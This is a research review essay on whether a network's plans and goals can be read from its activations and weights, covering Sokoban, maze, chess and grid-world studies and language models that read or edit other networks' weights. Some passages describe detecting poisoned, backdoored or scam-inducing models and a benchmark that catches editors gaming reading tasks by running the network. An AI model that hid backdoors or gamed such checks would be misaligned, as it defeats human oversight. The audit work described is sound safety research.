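In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player must push boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. It has three layers, each of which keeps 32 numbers in memory for every square, and it runs through all three layers three times before each move. It wasn't given a model of what its moves would do. Earlier work had found that DRC networks, the type used here, solve more levels if they get extra time before the first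 move. This suggested that the networks plan, but their behaviour alone couldn't establish that they do.

Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning network would store its plans square by square. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible predictions were up, down, left, right and never, and the researchers found the correct ones by watching the rest of the episode.

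Each probe had only 160 weights and used just the 32 numbers for the square in question. They did far better than control probes that used the board itself. Letting a probe also use the neighbouring squares made little difference, which suggests that the network stores each piece of information at the square it concerns.

When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. As the network ran, some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, often several at once. In one level, the arrows first showed an obvious but blocked route, then a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved as the network kept running.

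Examples like the blocked route are suggestive, but the researchers chose them, so editing the routes gives better evidence. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, and the agent normally took the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with vectors from untrained probes, scaled to a similar size. The table gives the success rates in percent, over 200 levels of each kind.

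| Layer edited | Agent's own route, trained probe | Agent's own route, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random probes did surprisingly well in some cases. Their results for the agent's own route had a standard deviation of over 30 percentage points, so some random vectors must have redirected the agent quite often. Perhaps disturbing the squares on the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. The most convincing case is redirecting a box by changing the third layer, because random vectors hardly ever worked there.

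The arrows represent future actions and influence the present one, so they are a plan in the sense used here. Bush and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the agent must also evaluate its plans by predicting their consequences. Their evidence for this evaluation is weaker because it rests largely on examples like the blocked route. They did find that the plans and the benefit from extra time appeared together during training. The more accurately probes could decode the routes at a given stage, the more additional levels the agent solved when given extra time.

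### How the weights build a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, manually inspected the 96 channels of another Sokoban network with the same architecture, without using probes. Each of the three layers has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of activations with one number for each square of the board.

The researchers found that 59 channels held routes, and called these path channels. One channel, for example, is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right. Some path channels, called long-term channels, store moves for later. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the first has happened.

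To check the labels, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps while letting the network recompute what it could from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%.

The researchers then worked out how the weights construct the routes. The network applies the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square. Suppose the channel for pushing a box right is active on the third square of a row. That push would put the box on the fourth square, so a plan-extension kernel activates the same channel there, then on the fifth square, and so on.

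Other kernels work backwards. If pushing the box right from the sixth square would put it on a target, they activate the fifth square, from which the box could reach the sixth. Weaker kernels connect channels for different directions, so that a route can turn when it can't continue straight. Together, the kernels encode how boxes move, which is part of the model that nobody gave the network.

The network puts negative values into the path channels at walls and other obstacles. The extension kernels carry these values back along the route, which erases its last few steps and lets another route replace it. When two routes start from the same box, their channels suppress each other until only the stronger route remains. Taufeeque and colleagues showed this in a level with two equally good routes, one starting down and the other right. After they removed the connections between the "down" and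 "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

An account like this should allow predictions about new situations. Taufeeque and colleagues reasoned from it that stronger extension kernels would keep longer routes stable. When they multiplied those kernels by 1.4, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, though it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards.

The account also helps explain the errors probes make. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement produced the intended action in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits based on a probe. The probe had given weight to channels that merely tended to vary with the plan. For box movement, the difference was small, 86.3% compared with 82.5%.

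Taufeeque and colleagues left a good deal unexplained. They couldn't label 21 of the 96 channels, and erasing the non-path channels hurt performance somewhat. The clean kernels in their diagrams are averages, and many individual kernels are shifted or have an extra square or two. The researchers aren't sure how the critic arrives at its estimate, but suggest it may count the active squares in the path channels.

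They also claim that the network is a learned optimiser whose path channels act as something like a value function. Targets add positive activation, obstacles add negative activation, and the agent takes the route with the strongest activation. This function differs from the training reward, which deducted 0.1 for every step, because the path channels don't record how long a route is. The agent still usually takes the shorter route because a shorter chain of activation connects box and target sooner. The researchers could exploit this dependence on timing to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

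Whether the network counts as an optimiser depends on whether positive activation at the targets amounts to a stored objective. The competition between routes compares alternatives, but biases in the kernels, such as a slight advantage for one direction, also affect which route wins. The case for a plan in this network is much stronger than the case for an objective.

### A target that an experimenter can move

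In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for an unintended goal inside one of the networks behind the maze-running mouse that kept going to the upper right corner. Langosco and colleagues had trained this 3.5-million-parameter network on mazes where the cheese was always within a 5-by-5 region in that corner.

The researchers first let the mouse run through about 5,000 new mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A simple statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time. Cheese that was close in a straight line attracted the mouse more, even after allowing for path length. The network therefore seems to pursue different goals in different mazes, and the choice isn't random.

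A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and found 11 with high activations wherever the cheese was. They then replaced the activations in those 11 channels with ones from another maze. This changed the most likely move at the fork in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

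The researchers then set a single activation, out of 32,768 in the layer, to a large positive value. The mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They couldn't send it everywhere, and the edit worked less well the further the target was from the path to the upper right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

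Mini and colleagues describe these channels as goal representations. The channels do represent a target, and changing them redirects the mouse. However, changing them is similar to giving false information, as in the corridor example. A mouse that always wanted cheese would also go to the wrong place if something made it register cheese there.

Another of their experiments fits this reading. They computed a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activations with cheese in the maze and without it. Subtracting this vector made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, and it often behaved as if the cheese weren't there. Adding the vector made no difference, though we might have expected it to increase the attraction if the vector measured how strongly the network was drawn to cheese. So the study found a movable target, but not what makes the network head for it in some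 mazes and for the corner in others. The study also didn't look for a stored route like those in Sokoban.

### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a search procedure written by people. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search procedure, so that it chose each move in a single pass, and found evidence that it looks ahead. The network had learned by imitating the results of searches by an earlier version, so it isn't a pure case of policy search, and finding look-ahead in it is a little less surprising than finding a plan in the Sokoban network.

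Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 chess puzzles. They dropped the ones that a weaker network could solve and the ones that Leela got wrong, which left about 22,500. In each puzzle, only one first move wins. The second move is the opponent's reply, and the third is the player's follow-up.

The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The researchers changed the board slightly so that the best move was different, ran the network on it, and patched the resulting activations into the run on the original board, one square at a time. Among the squares with no obvious role, patching the one where the third move would land did the most damage. On average, it was equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential of the other 61 was equivalent to reducing it only to 37%.

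They also found an attention head, a part of the network that moves information between squares, that seemed to carry information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In over 10% of puzzles, cutting one connection in this head, out of about 1.5 million in the network, had an effect large enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. A probe given the first move's landing square predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

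All this evidence comes from positions chosen as likely to require look-ahead, and the researchers didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied both how far ahead the network looks and whether it compares lines. He found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the seventh was faint. When he disturbed the squares involved in one promising line, the network often switched to an alternative, which suggests that it had represented both.

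However, Cruz found that the components involved varied with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had identified mattered most when the opponent captured on the square the player had just moved to, and much less in other patterns. Some components also behaved differently when checkmate was near. The network may therefore rely on several specialised mechanisms instead of one general procedure for looking ahead.

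A plan inside a network also doesn't necessarily determine what the network does. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's output stage to its intermediate layers to see which move each layer would have produced. They collected 8,648 difficult puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output was a different move. These puzzles also showed signs of look-ahead in the same places, though somewhat weaker. In 97.0% of them, the network's critic rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move the network played. CoinRun showed a similar split between actor and critic.

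The solution involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, but the network usually played a quiet move. Its late layers gave increasing weight to considerations such as king safety. When Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations away from safe play, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. A push towards aggression was always likely to help with puzzles full of sacrifices, so the figure doesn't mean that Leela would play better chess in general this way. But the result supports their explanation that a general leaning towards safe moves had overridden the solution. That leaning appears across thousands of positions, so it may reasonably count as a preference, at least within chess.

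### An agent with its goal built in

For all these networks, researchers had to work out the policy's goal. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a method in which the designers supply the goal. The agent gets one goal state, such as a position in a maze, and has to learn how to reach it without any reward from its environment.

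During training it learns a vector ψ(s) for every state s, and another vector for every action it can take there. Training makes an action's vector resemble the vectors of the states that tend to follow it. The policy then favours actions whose vectors resemble ψ(g), the vector of the goal. Bastankhah and colleagues proved that, if training aligns the vectors as intended, the policy maximises the discounted sum of

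ψ(s) · ψ(g)

over the states it visits. This dot product acts as an internal reward. If ψ(g) is (1, 0), then a state with the vector (0.8, 0.6) is worth 0.8, one with (0, 1) is worth nothing, and one with (-1, 0) is worth -1.

At the start of training, every state's vector is similar to the goal's vector, ψ(g). As the agent visits places without finding the goal, their vectors become less similar to ψ(g), and it moves on to places it hasn't tried. Once it reaches the goal, the vectors along the successful path become more similar to ψ(g). The agent explores systematically even though the method has no exploration bonus.

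The researchers tested this by changing the vectors in a maze with four rooms. When they gave one patch of floor the same vector as the goal, the agent visited it much more often, and detoured to it even on trips that ended at the real goal. When they gave a whole room the opposite vector, -ψ(g), the agent went around it. They also placed the agent close to the goal partway through training. The agent went to the nearest area whose vectors resembled the goal's, even when there was a shorter path to the goal itself.

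The vector ψ(g) meets the definition of an explicit goal representation, but we know where to find it because the designers built it into the method. The agent itself learned which states count as similar to the goal, and the detours show that it can pursue this similarity for its own sake. The Sokoban network received the target positions as input, but it had to learn from reward that the targets mattered.

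### Maps and plans in a language model

gpt-oss-20b, the language model that picked up useless keys, has no built-in grid that matches the world it acts in. Arghal and colleagues recorded its activations at the last three tokens before it began to reason about a move, and again after it had finished. They trained probes to say what each square of its grid contained. A small nonlinear probe was right about 70% of the time, and at best 75.7%, on 11-by-11 grids. A linear probe managed only 39.1% there.

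The decoded maps are imprecise. Even on 15-by-15 grids, they place the agent and the destination less than two squares from their true positions on average, but they often miss walls. Maps decoded after the model has reasoned are less accurate.

Arghal and colleagues used the decoded maps to test whether the model's mistakes made sense given what it represented. This test is useful because an agent with a poor map can fail to reach a goal that it is competently pursuing. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. But some moves will match by luck, since two of the four directions are often equally good on an open grid. In nearly all conditions, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the decoded map, so the map is at best a rough copy of whatever guides the model.

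They also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves at once. From the activations after reasoning, it got the first move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% before reasoning. This improvement is unsurprising if the model has just written down which way it will go. Longer sequences were easier to decode before reasoning, but even then the decoder got the first five moves right only 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would get 0.1%, but that is a weak baseline because sensible paths often continue in a straight line.

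The interventions mostly failed. Patching a single layer at the tokens where the probes had worked didn't change the model's moves. Patching changed them only when applied to all layers at once, and only at the tokens that describe the grid or at the one just before the move. Replacing every layer's activations for the grid is much like showing the model another grid. The study therefore found a coarse map and some information about upcoming moves, but didn't show that the model uses either in the form the probes decoded. Anthropic's researchers had more success with Claude Fable 5, whose behaviour changed when they pushed its activations away from a representation of the grader.

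### Putting activations into words

A probe can detect only what its designers chose to look for. In 2026 Anthropic introduced natural-language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. An autoencoder compresses its input and then rebuilds it from the compressed version. Here the compressed version is text, so one part of the system describes an activation and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that text.

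This could reveal something nobody had thought to probe for, which would be valuable when an agent's aims are unknown. A good reconstruction means that the text carries much of the information in the activation, but some sentences may still be false, because the description might include plausible guesses that don't affect the reconstruction. In principle, the two parts could also come to rely on a private code, in which the choice of words matters more than their meaning to a reader.

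A description, like a probe, may report information that the network doesn't use. If a description mentions a plan to go left, an experimenter could change "left" to "right", reconstruct the activation from the edited text, put it back into the network and see where the agent goes. This would test the description the way Bush and colleagues tested their arrows.

### How much did known solutions help?

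The Sokoban, maze, chess and grid-world studies all used tasks for which people already knew what a good solution looks like. Researchers could infer from the rules of Sokoban what a plan would have to contain, the chess puzzle collection listed the winning moves, and a standard algorithm found the shortest paths in the gpt-oss-20b study. Jenner and colleagues say they knew what reasoning to look for because people know how to build chess engines. Without known solutions, the researchers would have had far more trouble choosing what to probe for and designing edits with predictable results.

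Bush and colleagues very likely guessed correctly how the network stores its routes, since their edits worked 98.8% of the time in the third layer. But researchers who test a good guess mainly find the parts of a network that match it. Jenner and colleagues left out the positions Leela got wrong, and Sandmann and colleagues later found that in positions of that kind, a preference for safety overrode the look-ahead.

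The layout of the networks also helped. In the Sokoban, maze and chess networks, activations correspond to places on the board, so a researcher can draw a route or a target as a picture. The results for gpt-oss-20b were much weaker, even though its grid world task was easier than chess and had equally well-known solutions. But gpt-oss-20b is also far larger and was trained differently, so we can't attribute the difference to layout alone.

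Plans may be the easiest thing to find this way, because researchers can check a decoded route against the policy's next few moves in the same episode. To establish a preference, they need to offer the policy different outcomes in different circumstances, and a Sokoban network can't do much except push boxes. The choice between cheese and corner and Leela's leaning towards safe moves are the closest these studies come to establishing one. A language model doing open-ended work could have a much wider range of aims, and there is often no correct route to compare with its activations. Researchers also can't train a probe for an aim they don't suspect, because they have no labelled examples of it.

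## Can a network's purpose be read from its weights alone?

A network's weights and architecture determine what it does on every input, including inputs no one has tested. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) asked why researchers don't simply train a second network to turn the first one's weights into an interpretation. Much of the earlier work had trained such networks to predict simpler properties, such as the first network's test score or training settings.

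### Readers trained on many networks

An ordinary critic predicts the return of one policy and goes out of date as that policy changes. In 2020 Francesco Faccio, Louis Kirsch and Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed parameter-based value functions, which take the policy's parameters, θ, as an input. The simplest, V(θ), predicts the expected return J(θ). To train it, researchers collect many policies, measure their returns, and adjust V until its predictions fit. V is a neural network, so a search can follow its slope with respect to θ without running new episodes. Some policies Faccio and colleagues found this way did better than any in V's training data.

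In the corridor, V would learn the function s(w + b) and predict 0.982 for (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2). It takes both parameters as inputs, but its training does not push it to separate policies that earn the same return. If the researcher also measured returns with the coin on the left, another reader could learn s(w - b), which has a different value for each of the three policies. The weights contained this difference from the start, but a reader could learn to find it only after someone had moved the coin and labeled some policies with the new returns.

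Reordering a network's units changes the list of weights but not the policy, and trained readers also have to account for this. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) mentions specialised architectures that do so. In later work, Faccio and colleagues avoided the problem by having the reader learn a few "probing states", run the policy on them, and predict the return from the policy's actions. This is an efficient way to examine behaviour, but it does not read the weights. Three probing states were enough to copy a near-optimal policy for a simulated swimmer, and five were enough for a hopper.

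*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Weight Oracles, which are language models fine-tuned to read raw weights. They learn in stages and use ordinary code for any calculation that involves no weights. They reach up to 99% accuracy on held-out cases when simulating small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Simulation adds little, though, because running the network gives the same outputs.

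### An off-the-shelf reader

On 2 November 2026 Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab of MIT published the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They had given GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model, the weights of other networks and asked it to read, repair or write them without gradient descent.

In the best-known test, Astra received the weights of four small game-playing policies as text. It had no tools and couldn't run the networks, but the prompt explained that each policy saw a 10-by-10 grid with separate channels for the agent, moving objects, reward targets, obstacles and the previous frame. Astra recognised the policies for Pong, Pac-Man and Breakout. It labelled the one for Freeway "Frogger", a similar game about crossing a busy road.

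Astra also identified the shape that a small image generator drew and the language of a tiny transformer's training text. It couldn't tell from the weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic (inclined to agree with or flatter the user). It could tell after the researchers let it inspect the models' attention patterns, which are activations rather than weights.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites a critic, Matthew Honnibal, who counted only three experiments that used raw weights alone. Every experiment on language models gave Astra a Python environment.

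### Naming a task

Goworek and colleagues, at the Alan Turing Institute in London, began their replication the day after the post appeared. They showed Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each of the four game networks three times, and each model named the game correctly in all 12 cases. When the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so the models hadn't been guessing from the format of the prompt.

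But most of the evidence was in the first layer. Each of its weights connects one hidden unit to one type of object in one square. During training, a weight's gradient is proportional to its input, so if a moving object never appears in a square, the weights for that input keep their small starting values. The trained layer so contains a rough map of where each type of object appeared. Sean Goedecke, another early critic, drew these maps with a few lines of code. In the maps for the agent channel, a person can recognise the paddle's row in Breakout, the paddle's column in Pong and Pac-Man's maze without help from Astra.

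To find out whether Astra could read more than the map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three other games. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which the agent walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "no-op" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs, but it wrongly said that the agent collected moles by stepping on them and should avoid "no-op". In another game, the agent was an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that fired at it. Astra correctly described an agent that moved down past hazards to a target on the bottom row, but it never identified the ship as the source of the hazards, and it called the game Frogger every time.

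Astra did better in one of its three runs on the third game, a shooter whose agent can't leave the middle row. It noticed that "up" and "down" had strong weights even though the agent never moved up or down, and inferred that these actions fired shots. It gave its answer 64% confidence. Astra didn't make this inference in the other two runs.

Ahmed tested Claude Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, again with no tools and no way to run them. These networks aren't policies, but they allow a control. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. In the usual class order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 are vehicles and the other six are animals. Opus named the dataset with 90% confidence and correctly found the two groups in the last layer's weights.

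Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus found the groups at their new positions but still named the classes in the usual order, so it identified automobile and truck as deer and horse. All nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. With shuffled weights, it still guessed CIFAR-10, at 45% confidence, and didn't detect the shuffling.

Opus misread a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. It correctly found a feature that responded to dark green and favoured output 4, which stood for trees, but it decided that the network sorted photographs of animals and that output 4 was "frog". Ahmed ran most of these tests only once and on a different model from Astra, so they don't refute the MIT results. But they do show that a reader can extract correct facts from the weights and then interpret them from its memory of famous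 datasets.

Opus used a running average stored with the weights to work out that one network had stopped training after three updates. The average starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its old value at each update, so for a unit whose activations hardly vary, it is near 0.9³ = 0.729 after three updates.

### Tracing a computation

Recognising that a network plays Pong is much easier than explaining how it plays. The best evidence that language models can give such an explanation comes from networks that a language model wrote.

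Takehi and colleagues had Astra write all 20,486 weights of a Breakout policy in one reply, without testing it. The policy scored 517, while a network of the same design trained with PPO for 500 million steps scored 25. Three new attempts by Goworek and colleagues scored 514, 550 and 307. They suspect the PPO score is a weak comparison, since other researchers have reported about 679 for a well-tuned version, though perhaps scored differently. Astra's networks averaged the same score on mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout that exist nowhere else, so Astra hadn't memorised a network.

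Goworek and colleagues then asked Astra and Opus 5.5 to translate one of these networks into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. In both accounts, two hidden units track the ball's direction, another four compute where it will come down, and the next layer moves the paddle to that spot.

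Neither translation shows any connection from the bricks to the paddle. Breaking bricks is the only way to earn points in Breakout, yet this policy scores over 500 without using any information about them. Someone who traced every weight correctly would find a rule for returning the ball, but they would have to know the game or ask Astra to learn that the rule's purpose is to break bricks.

This network is unusually easy to trace because it is a short program written as weights. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and its decision units switch fully on or off. A PPO network of the same design uses nearly all its weights, most of them small, and nobody has reported a similarly exact translation of one. Astra also wrote much weaker networks for recognising handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program. They got about 50% right, compared with 82% for a method that just compares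 each image with the average picture of each digit.

Ahmed's sessions suggest that Opus misreads trained networks partly because it examines only some of the weights. It reported reading the first and last layers closely but only sampling the middle. In one session it looked at 10 of 78 hidden units, concluded that the evidence for a class fell steadily from the top of the image to the bottom, and took this as a sign of "heads and ears". Across all 78 units, however, the evidence peaked in the second row. Few readers could follow 125,000 weights by hand in one reply, so the failure is partly a limit of the test. Ahmed proposes a more direct test in which the model is given a single input and asked for the exact output.

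### Making a useful edit

In the MIT post's most widely reported result, Astra repaired Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 0.8 billion parameters that tended to repeat itself endlessly on maths problems. Astra could inspect and change the weights in Python, and run the model on practice problems for up to 50 rounds. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that the successful session took about 20.3 hours.

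Astra traced the repetition to a direction that layers 15 and 19 wrote into the model's activations, and weakened it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, gives these results:

| Measure | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 7.9 | 48.1 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 13.8 | 67.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0 | 62.3 |
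| Maths answers cut off at 32,768 tokens | 93 | 33.1 |

The last row explains most of the others. Only about 7% of the maths answers reached an end before the edit, compared with about 67% afterwards. Before the edit, the model could therefore hardly score much above 7%, however good its maths was. The score on following instructions also tripled, which we would expect if the edit reduced repetition but not if it improved algebra. Goworek and colleagues cite a further check by Curtis Pyke, who found that the gain shrinks sharply when the program that picks each token uses different settings.

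Takehi and colleagues tested this explanation on Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely gets stuck. Astra could raise its MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%. *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, explains that Gemma's ordinary mistakes in arithmetic and algebra didn't come from one local fault that an edit could remove. The post also reported that Astra repaired a policy, a failing controller for a simulated car. According to *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Astra did this in a single reply by changing 3.5% of the controller's weights.

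An edit can also give a model a narrow new skill. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, gave four frontier models 16 examples of a simple task, such as finding antonyms or doubling a number. Each had to edit a small Qwen model so that it could do the task without seeing the examples. The unedited model scored about 0% without examples and 89.3% with them in its prompt. Including unfinished attempts, the four editors' average scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.6%, while ordinary fine-tuning scored between 86.5% and 88.2%.

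However, the edits were brittle. When Skianis and Likas reworded the prompt as a question and answer, accuracy after edits by Claude Fable 5.1 fell to 13%. The editors had also run the model up to 50 times. They usually measured how the examples shifted its activations and wrote that shift into the weights, so these edits depended heavily on activations.

With enough runs of the network, an editor can improve it without understanding the weights, by trying changes and keeping the ones that score better, as in hill climbing. Marasini and colleagues designed WeightBench to prevent this. Its software records every calculation on the weights and looks for sequences that amount to running the network, which the reading tasks forbid. It sets suspicious attempts aside with a score of zero. The score for an edit also falls if the network gets worse at other things, so a 10% drop in that performance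 lowers the score by 20%. The table gives scores out of 1 for three of the five models tested on the benchmark's 42 tasks.

| Type of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol | DeepSeek v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights (10 tasks) | 0.744 | 0.928 | 0.470 |
| Repairing networks (13) | 0.404 | 0.571 | 0.187 |
| Recognising impossible edits (5) | 0.492 | 0.260 | 0.181 |
| Writing networks (6) | 0.829 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
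| Compressing networks without data (8) | 0.207 | 0.220 | 0.238 |

GPT-6.1-sol's repair score covers only nine tasks because the researchers didn't run it on the four involving endless reasoning loops. Nobody had yet reviewed the suspicious runs, which included 11 of Opus's 77, so the true scores could be higher. Even so, the models were much better at reading and writing small networks than at repairing language models. The scores for recognising impossible edits are the most worrying for anyone relying on a model's diagnosis. Opus scored about 0.5, which is what guessing would achieve, so it couldn't distinguish a blocked skill, as in Qwen, from a missing one, as in Gemma.

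In *Do We Really Need an LLM for Weight-Space Programming?*, Yao (2026) argues that a fixed procedure can make many of these edits without a language model. To repair a damaged network, the procedure looks for weight matrices with numbers far larger than the rest and clips those numbers. On one small damaged network, it succeeded in all five trials, taking 0.16 seconds each. An agent built on a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters succeeded in four and took about two minutes.

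For endless reasoning, Yao's procedure averages the model's activations during repetitive passages and removes the part they share with normal reasoning. That leaves a direction d. The procedure then changes the weights w that determine the score for ending the reasoning:

w ← w + γd,

where γ sets the strength. If the current activations are h, the score for stopping rises by γ(d · h), which is large when h resembles a loop and close to zero during normal work. On Qwen3.5-0.8B, Yao reports a rise from 14.1% to 52.3% on GSM8K and from 9.6% to 29.6% on MATH-500. These figures aren't comparable with Astra's, because Yao cut answers off at 1,024 and 1,408 tokens, where stopping early helps more. A search that tried random perturbations, with the same number of runs, produced no improvement on either test.

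I think Yao is right that a useful edit is poor evidence that the editor could read the weights. But the procedure has its diagnoses built in. Yao already knew, partly from the MIT post, that reasoning models get stuck in loops, whereas Astra had to find the loop for itself. The procedure made no repair in any of three trials on a backdoor hidden in a vision model's output layer, a fault it wasn't well suited to.

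Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that Astra can probably make such diagnoses only because it trained on earlier experiments by people. That wouldn't make the ability less useful, but it could make it less reliable on mechanisms nobody has described.

### Identifying a preference

The audits by Goworek and colleagues more directly address what a network is disposed to do. The researchers gave Astra the weights of two small language models as text and told it that one was poisoned, meaning trained to write gibberish after a certain keyword. Astra could read the files but not run any code.

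Astra picked the right model in all 10 runs when the poison had been part of training from the start. It identified the poisoned model from a few rarely used tokens whose weights had been trained only in that model. Astra took these tokens for the trigger, but they probably came from the gibberish. When the poison was in a short extra stage at the end of training, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs, and random guessing would do at least as well about one time in six. Astra never found the keyword or described the behaviour.

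In a harder test, the researchers trained four adapters, which are small sets of changes to a model's weights. Two gave the model a harmless personality, such as a gloomy robot's, and two made it lie or run a scam. Astra picked the malicious adapter from a pair in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would do that well only about 1% of the time, but all 32 cases used the same four adapters, so the result may depend on something particular to them. Astra couldn't identify what the malicious adapters did. When the malicious adapter made the model behave badly only after a keyword, Astra did no better than chance.

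These audits test whether a reader can find the network that someone has tampered with. None of the studies gave a reader policies trained on the same task that pursued different outcomes, like the corridor policies (4, 0) and (0, 4). In the game test, the policies came from different games, so a reader could identify them from where objects had appeared, without learning anything about what the agent would choose if two of those objects were in different places.

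The missing test would take fairly little compute. Each policy would move around a small grid that contains a coin and a lamp. In the first stage of training, the two objects appear in separate, random squares, and half the policies earn reward for reaching the coin and half for reaching the lamp. In the second stage, the objects are always side by side, and every policy earns the same reward for reaching the pair. Both objects appear in the same places equally often for all the policies, so a map of the first layer shouldn't reveal which object a policy was first rewarded for reaching.

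The researcher next separates the objects again, without further training, and records which one each policy goes to. Brown and Young's mazes suggest that many policies should still favour the object that earned reward first. The reader then gets the weights of one policy that goes to the coin and one that goes to the lamp, and has to say which is which. With 40 pairs, someone guessing at random would get 27 or more right only about 2% of the time.

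A simple rule, such as choosing the object with the larger input weights, might also pass. The set should therefore include policies that avoid one of the objects, since avoiding a lamp also takes large weights on the lamp. The researcher could also swap the words "coin" and "lamp" in half the prompts, much as Ahmed renumbered the outputs. A reader that relies on the weights would swap its answers, while one that relies on the assumption that agents usually collect coins would not change them.

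A reader that passed the test could try to reverse a policy's choice by editing its weights without first running it. If the edited coin-seeking policy went to the lamp in new grids and still found its way around walls, the reader would have found something that controls the preference.

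## Can the search be made to produce readable policies?

Engineers can try to produce a policy that is easier to read instead of trying to interpret a finished network. They could change how the search proceeds, restrict the network it works on, search over programs instead of weights, or keep the goal in a separate part of the system.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Some of the best evidence that the search affects legibility comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A small network generated each image by taking the coordinates of a pixel and returning its colour. Visitors saw 15 images at a time and picked the ones they liked. A version of NEAT, the genetic algorithm that also changes a network's wiring, then mutated the chosen networks to make the next 15. The site set no target, but one line of images eventually produced a picture of a skull.

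Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, trained a second network to draw the same skull. It had the evolved network's architecture, converted to standard layers, but it started with random weights and was trained by gradient descent to match the colour of each pixel. The two networks' final pictures look identical. Each hidden unit has one activation per pixel, so its activations can also be displayed as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appeared early, and later units added features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the output layer, and the pictures from earlier units were a disorderly patchwork.

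They also changed the weights one at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, changing a weight only distorted the picture. The researchers picked these examples to show each network at its best, but they also published the full set.

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network handle what is really one regularity, and entangled because features that ought to vary independently change together. A unified factored representation has neither fault. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a small example, the V-shaped function

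k|x| = k(max(0, x) + max(0, -x)).

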